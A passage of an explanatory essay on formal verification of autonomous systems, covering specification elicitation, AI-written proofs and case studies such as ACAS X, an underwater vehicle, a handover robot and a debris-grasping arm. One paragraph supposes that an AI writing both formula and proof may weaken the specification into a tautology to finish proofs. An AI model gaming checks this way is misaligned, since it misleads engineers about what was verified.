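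In the lane example, a good question would be whether a car that is in the lane only from 3 to 4 seconds is acceptable. If the user says no, the program can discard both F_[0,5] L and the tautology. If every question halved the number of candidates, 20 answers would reduce a million formulas to one. People also seem to judge single behaviours more accurately than whole specifications. Siu and colleagues found this difference when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on single behaviours and compared the results with their own on whole specifications. The comparison is rough, because Greenman's participants had more training and only two answers to choose from.

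A single wrong label eliminates the correct formula, and if the correct formula wasn't among the candidates, the program may return another that fits every answer so far. The method works with sequences of separate steps and doesn't handle time limits in seconds. For a car, somebody would also have to show the user unusual situations, such as A dropping back behind B.

### When proofs become cheap

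Language models have made faster progress with proofs than with specifications. Donaldson describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change. He had never used the proof assistant Lean, but with AI he made very rapid progress on a sizeable proof about randomly generated data and Turing machines. He has since started Keystone, an ARIA-funded project by Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build verified software for running language models. This is one specialist's experience, and his theorem concerned mathematical objects rather than a physical machine, but the four-week Signal project described earlier also suggests that progress with proofs has been fast.

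Writing proofs is a task well suited to an unreliable AI, because a small conventional program can check every step. There is no equivalent check that a formula expresses what people want. Many specialists therefore expect that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification will become the main difficulty.

According to Donaldson, CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, has 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq: about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 that define what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 for the proof. If AI wrote the proof, people would no longer need to read three-quarters of the text. They would still need to check that the definitions of C and of the machine's language are right, because a compiler proved correct for a slightly different language is of little use.

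The interviews by Brugger and colleagues support the argument only in part. In some projects, writing the specification was already the bottleneck. But 12 of the 29 interviewees named the proof itself among the hardest parts, and 12 mentioned the problem of keeping proofs up to date when the code changes. Proofs that took little effort would remove an obstacle for them. Eight looked forward to AI help with both proofs and specifications.

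Donaldson also disputes an older view that the specification is the easy part, having found specifications harder to write than Hall suggested. In a well-known list of myths about formal methods, Hall argued that practising engineers already know enough mathematics to write them. Donaldson also cites a study suggesting that proof length grows with the square of statement length, so a specification twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. If proofs were easy to produce, long specifications would become practical for the first time, and people would then have to check them.

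Easily produced proofs could also make specifications easier to check. Twelve of the 29 interviewees described finding errors in a program or its specification as a success of verification. Engineers could test a formula by trying to prove dozens of small theorems about it. For the faulty rule about cutting in, the proof of "A may always return to the lane behind B" would fail immediately. But somebody has to think of testing that theorem, and the people who forgot about dropping back when they wrote the rule may forget it again when they check it.

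Having the same AI write both the formula and the proof creates a further risk. Tautologies are the easiest formulas to prove, so a system rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to weaken the specification. People do this too, though usually openly. One interviewee spoke of "reducing our expectations" when a proof would not work. It is sensible to lock the formula and run the checks for tautologies and vacuous truth before the proof begins.

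Specification was already a bottleneck for autonomous systems before AI could write proofs, as in the 2015 flight-control case study, so saying that the bottleneck "moves" to specification exaggerates the change.

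## How the obstacles combine in whole systems

A correct specification can still require too much computation to check, or depend on assumptions that do not hold on the road. Engineers who verify a whole system face all five obstacles at once, and a remedy for one often makes another worse.

### Spending the same ten metres

In the overtaking example, the automated car A and the oncoming car C need at most 250 of the 260 metres between them, which leaves 10 metres to spare. Each of these changes uses up about 5 of them:

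- To allow for uncertainty, engineers assume that C may drive at 26 metres per second instead of 25.
- A's computer takes 0.1 seconds longer to issue the command to move back.
- Regulators who side with the driver of the slower car B require a gap of 21 metres instead of 20.
- To reduce the number of states tenfold, engineers store C's position only to the nearest 10 metres, so it can be wrong by 5.

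The proof still holds with any one of these changes but fails with any two. If the rounding is one of the two, the failure is a false alarm, because the real cars are no closer together than before. Engineers can restore the proof by letting A overtake only when C is at least 270 metres away, but passengers will then spend more time behind slow cars.

Simplifying the specification also has a drawback. Dropping the exception for an ambulance coming up behind makes the formula shorter and easier to check, but a car that satisfies the shorter formula may block the ambulance. To keep the exception, the model must include the ambulance's position and speed, which multiplies the number of states by 15,500.

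Four projects on real machines had to make similar choices. Their methods range from a single large proof about aircraft to a combination of proof, simulation and physical tests on a robot arm.

### ACAS X: a proof that contradicts the real system

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent collisions between large aircraft by telling pilots to climb or descend. (The ACAS Xu benchmark networks belong to the ACAS X version for unmanned aircraft.) The system looks up its advice in a large table computed in advance by solving a Markov decision process.

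Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, asked in which situations a given piece of advice is safe. They treated the space around an aircraft as a flat cylinder, like a hockey puck, that the other aircraft must not enter. As *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) explains, they also chose a frame of reference that reduces an encounter in three dimensions to two, height and horizontal distance. The theorem, in the form that *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives it, is essentially

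(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] no collision.

Here init stands for a few simple starting conditions, and L is true if the pilot can follow the current advice indefinitely without a collision. In each cycle, the system either issues new advice that passes the test L or leaves the old advice in place (skip). The aircraft then accelerates accordingly and moves. The star means the cycle can run any number of times, and the square brackets again mean "after every run".

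The theorem covers any system whose advice always passes the test, but it does not show that ACAS X is such a system. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared the theorem with the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases in which the system's advice conflicted with the theorem.

In an invented example, two aircraft at the same height are 12,500 feet apart and approach each other at 800 feet per second. After 15 seconds they will be within 500 feet horizontally, and by then they must be at least 100 feet apart vertically. The system advises one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second, and the aircraft can increase its climb rate by 8 feet per second each second. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, the aircraft gains 211 feet in time. If the pilot takes 10 seconds, it gains only 86 feet, so the same advice is unsafe. The theorem depends on assumptions like these, including one about the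 pilot's reaction time.

A conflict is also not always dangerous, because L requires that the pilot will never need further advice, whereas ACAS X can correct weak advice a few seconds later. A longer version of the paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), adapts the proof to account for later advice. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models encounters as games, in which one side's choices have to work whatever the other side does.

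The proof covers infinitely many positions and speeds, which flight testing cannot do, but it took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*. Part of the difficulty was that the natural definition of L refers to all future moments, while a quick comparison with real advice needs a formula that uses only the present positions and speeds. The 2022 paper presents a method that generates such a formula automatically from the aircraft's path.

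### An underwater vehicle that computes its reachable set as it goes

The underwater vehicle mentioned earlier, which follows a pipe or cable by sonar, is a low-cost BlueROV from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. It has to navigate without GPS, and currents push it off course. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes its surroundings as only partially known, so engineers could not build one reliable model in advance.

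They dealt with part of this uncertainty by using online reachability, in which the vehicle's software computes reachable sets during the mission from up-to-date information about the surroundings. Suppose engineers know only that the current flows at up to 0.5 metres per second in an unknown direction. Over a minute, it could carry the vehicle 30 metres off course, and a reachable set that large would probably touch an obstacle. If the vehicle can estimate the current to within 0.1 metres per second and looks only 10 seconds ahead, the error shrinks to at most 1 metre.

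Checking only the next 10 seconds creates a new deadline, because the result is useless if it arrives after they have passed. It can also miss later dangers, since a vehicle that is safe for that long may be heading into a space it can't escape.

The engineers drew two kinds of diagram to connect the reachable sets with the evidence from their other proofs and simulations. A bowtie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, with its possible causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards against each in between. Goal Structuring Notation sets out an assurance case as a tree in which evidence supports the smallest claims and those claims support larger ones.

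For example, the claim "the vehicle does not hit an obstacle" might depend on three others: the network marks every obstacle in the sonar image, the planner chooses a path around it, and the vehicle stays on that path. Reachability analysis can support the last claim well. The first is harder to support because nobody can define all sonar images of an obstacle. The diagram is valuable because it shows where the argument is weak, but it does not make the argument stronger. The workshop report still lists uncertain surroundings and partial observation as open problems for this vehicle.

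### A robot that hands over a table leg

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied a robot called BERT 2 that helps a person assemble a table. BERT 2 holds out a table leg and decides whether the person is ready to take it by checking that they are looking at the leg, have a hand on it and are pulling gently. If all three sensors confirm this in time, the robot lets go.

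Webster and colleagues observe that no method, whether model checking, simulation or experiments with a real person, is both thorough and realistic. In corroborative verification, engineers apply several methods to the same requirement and compare the results. If the results disagree, a model, a formalised requirement or a tool contains a mistake, and the engineers look for it and try again.

The formal model was about 300 lines of code for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. In it, the person is never distracted, and each sensor is right 95 per cent of the time. Webster and colleagues had no measurements and chose this figure as a first estimate. The model's clock counts tenths of a second and has reached 26 seconds when the robot first checks its sensors, so the clock can multiply the number of states by more than 260.

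A longer time limit makes the robot more productive but less safe, because it allows more readings, as a rough calculation from the sensor figure shows. If the person is ready, all three sensors confirm it with a probability of 0.95³, or 86 per cent. That meets the laboratory requirement that 60 per cent of handovers succeed, but not the factory requirement of 95 per cent. A second reading raises the success rate to 98 per cent if the errors are independent. But if the person has a hand on the leg and is pulling while looking away, the robot wrongly lets go with a probability of 4.5 per cent after one reading, 9 per cent after two and 37 per cent after ten.

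One of the formulas also illustrates how a requirement can change when engineers formalise it. The requirement is that if the person is ready, the robot hands over the leg. The formula is

G (robotState = GPLOk → F robotState = handoverSuccessful).

In the model, the robot enters the state GPLOk only when its sensors report that gaze, pressure and location are all acceptable. If a sensor keeps wrongly reporting that the person is looking away until time runs out, the condition never becomes true, so the formula holds even though the person was ready and received nothing. The separate requirement on the success rate would reveal such failures, which is a good reason to check both.

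Webster and colleagues first compared the success rates from formal verification, simulation and experiment, because percentages show considerable differences between models even when two methods would both return "true". They found discrepancies and revised their models until the three methods agreed.

This is useful for finding mistakes, but agreement after revision is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt. If engineers adjust a model to match an experiment, the match does not independently confirm either, though a match with new experiments would. For the factory requirement, 59 successful handovers in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that the robot meets it. That is feasible in a laboratory, but tests of this kind cannot confirm that the robot almost never injures anyone.

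### A robot arm that grasps space debris

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) verified an almost finished system. In this system, a spacecraft approaches a spent rocket motor, photographs it with a depth camera, chooses the best place to grasp its nozzle and pulls the motor closer.

They began by describing the system's parts and the data that pass between them in AADL, a standard language for modelling hardware and software together. This led them to split one piece of software into two, one for cleaning up the camera's image and one for choosing the grasp. They then wrote 20 requirements in FRET's structured English and checked them in different ways:

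- They proved five requirements about the two pieces of software with Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove a contract for each function.
- They generated monitors for eight requirements, including one of the five, and ran them on recorded data from a simulator and from a physical testbed.
- They checked three by other means, such as placing the camera at the required distance by hand.

The remaining five are either general requirements that the others spell out or details of a monitored one.

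The Dafny proof applies to a translation of the original Python program. Dafny lacked the library functions that the program uses, so the team wrote simplified versions. The translation also treats numbers as exact, while a real computer rounds them. The specification further limits what the proof shows. It requires only that the cleaned-up image contain at least one point and no more points than the original, so a filter that removes nothing would satisfy it.

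Another requirement is that the software must generate "several candidate grasping points". The formal version is length(grasps) ≥ 0. A list can't have a negative length, so this formula is always true, even if the software finds no grasping points. FRET still translated it into temporal logic. The fault is small, but it appears in a published case study by specialists in formal methods.

The spacecraft met its requirements in the simulator but violated two of them on the testbed, where one robot arm stood in for the spacecraft and another imitated a weightless target. The gripper had to apply 180 newtons, its maximum force, but did not always reach it. The arm had to pull the target at least 0.3 metres, but its safety mode stopped it earlier. Farrell and colleagues lowered the requirements to 100 newtons and 0.2 metres.

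They also tested the monitors by reducing the force to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations.

### What the physical tests added

The table shows how each project handled the five obstacles.

| Project | Scalability | Uncertainty | Time | Subjectivity | Complex specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Two dimensions instead of three; hundreds of hours of human work | Assumptions about the pilot | Continuous motion and a reaction time | Fixed size of the forbidden zone | One safety property, with a complicated safe region |
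| Underwater vehicle | Separate checks of networks and parts of the control loop | Reachable sets computed during the mission | Results needed before they are out of date | One agreed mission | Claims split up in an assurance case |
| Handover robot | Small model of the person and the robot | Assumed sensor error rates | Clock in tenths of a second; time limit for the decision | Success rate of 95 or 60 per cent, depending on the setting | Requirements as text, program checks and formulas |
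| Debris robot | Proof about two pieces of software | Target assumed to be motionless | Recorded events checked in order | Limits set by the engineers | 20 requirements, two of them changed after physical tests |

The subjectivity column contains the least. In each project, the engineers decided what counted as good enough or followed an existing convention, and nobody had to reconcile people with opposing interests. The four projects therefore offer little guidance on how to verify a car whose passengers and other road users want different things.

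The physical debris tests, which revealed the weak gripper, are the best evidence here of what another method can add. The Dafny proof could not have revealed this problem, because it concerns the choice of a grasping point. The simulation did not reveal it either, because the simulated gripper reached its full force. However, someone who compared the requirement with the gripper's specifications might have noticed that the required force was the gripper's maximum, with no tolerance. Physical tests are useful partly because they force engineers to look at such details.

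Lowering the limits was reasonable if the new ones still serve their purpose. Experiments supported the range of 100 to 180 newtons, and the test at 40 newtons showed that too little force loses the target. For the pulling distance, the team relied on similar real cases. But changes like these are easy to lose track of. The paper still lists the old limits in its requirements, and it gives the pulling distance in metres in one place and in centimetres in another. The recorded data contain the number 0.301 without a unit, so a monitor cannot detect whether the units have been confused.

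None of the debris tests examined whether the robot can grasp a tumbling target, though spent rocket stages can tumble. The target was motionless in the simulation and before contact on the testbed, so the team's test setup satisfied the requirement that the target must not move. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would need some way to check that the target is motionless. Two methods that share an assumption, as the simulation and testbed did here, can both miss the same danger.

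Projects also combine methods in different ways. In the handover project, three methods checked the same requirement, so each could reveal errors in the others. In the debris project, the methods mostly covered different requirements, and only one requirement had both a proof and a monitor. Dividing the requirements this way extends coverage but provides few cross-checks.

A third combination, which takes little effort and seems underused, is to have monitors check the assumptions of a proof. The Dafny proof assumes that the camera delivers at least one point, and a monitor checks that it does. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes the same approach for a simulated Mars rover, where monitors check the assumptions of a Dafny proof at run time. Monitors can prevent accidents only if they run during the mission, but in the debris project they analysed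 recordings afterwards. Even a live alarm would have left little time to react in the test with reduced force, because the target slipped immediately after the force dropped.

### What the 2026 workshop report recommends

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* grew out of a five-day meeting of 30 specialists in June 2024. It discusses 11 case studies, including the debris, underwater and handover projects. ACAS X is not one of them, so it is a useful outside test of the recommendations.

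The main recommendation is to combine methods, both on the same component and across different ones. Mousavi and colleagues go further and argue that a single modelling language or tool for everything is neither feasible nor desirable. Comparing results exposed mistakes in both the debris and handover projects, which supports combining methods. ACAS X shows that one method can also achieve a lot. Even so, Jeannin and colleagues found the conflicts only when they compared their theorem with the real system, which is a kind of cross-check.

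The report also recommends contracts for components, including perception, with guarantees that can include deadlines and probabilities. The debris project supports this most clearly. Its engineers could verify the software late because it divided easily into parts with well-defined inputs and outputs, and Farrell and colleagues conclude that more modular systems are easier to verify. The sonar network shows the limit of this approach, because a contract for perception still needs a definition of what the network should detect.

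According to the report, engineers should work on reliability throughout a system's life, from requirements to operation. The debris team only partly agrees. They would have preferred to plan for verification from the beginning, but having a working system helped them find special cases that violated their requirements. Early requirements for a new kind of machine, such as the figure of 180 newtons, are partly guesses, so engineers should expect to revise them after the first physical tests.

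Another recommendation is to connect models, code and monitors so that engineers verify the same system that runs. All the projects needed this. The Dafny proof applies to a translation of the program, and the ACAS X theorem applies to any system that follows a rule that the actual ACAS X sometimes broke.

The report's timetable is cautious. It puts shared benchmarks and standard forms of evidence within 10 years, compatible tools and contract languages for components 10 to 20 years away, and self-verifying systems and broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away. It also puts the automatic generation of monitors 10 to 20 years away. The debris team was already generating monitors from requirements in 2022, but the timetable refers to a harder version, for systems that change while they run. AI tools that write proofs and code may well make the software available sooner, but they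 will do less to speed up physical tests or the work of regulators.

The report does not explain how to combine the evidence. It raises the questions of whether different methods provide different levels of confidence, whether anyone can calculate an overall level, and how engineers can be sure that two methods are checking the same property. The last question matters in the handover project, where the written requirement is about a person who is ready, but the condition in the formula is that the sensors report that the person is ready. A model checker and an observer in the laboratory could therefore both report success while checking different properties.
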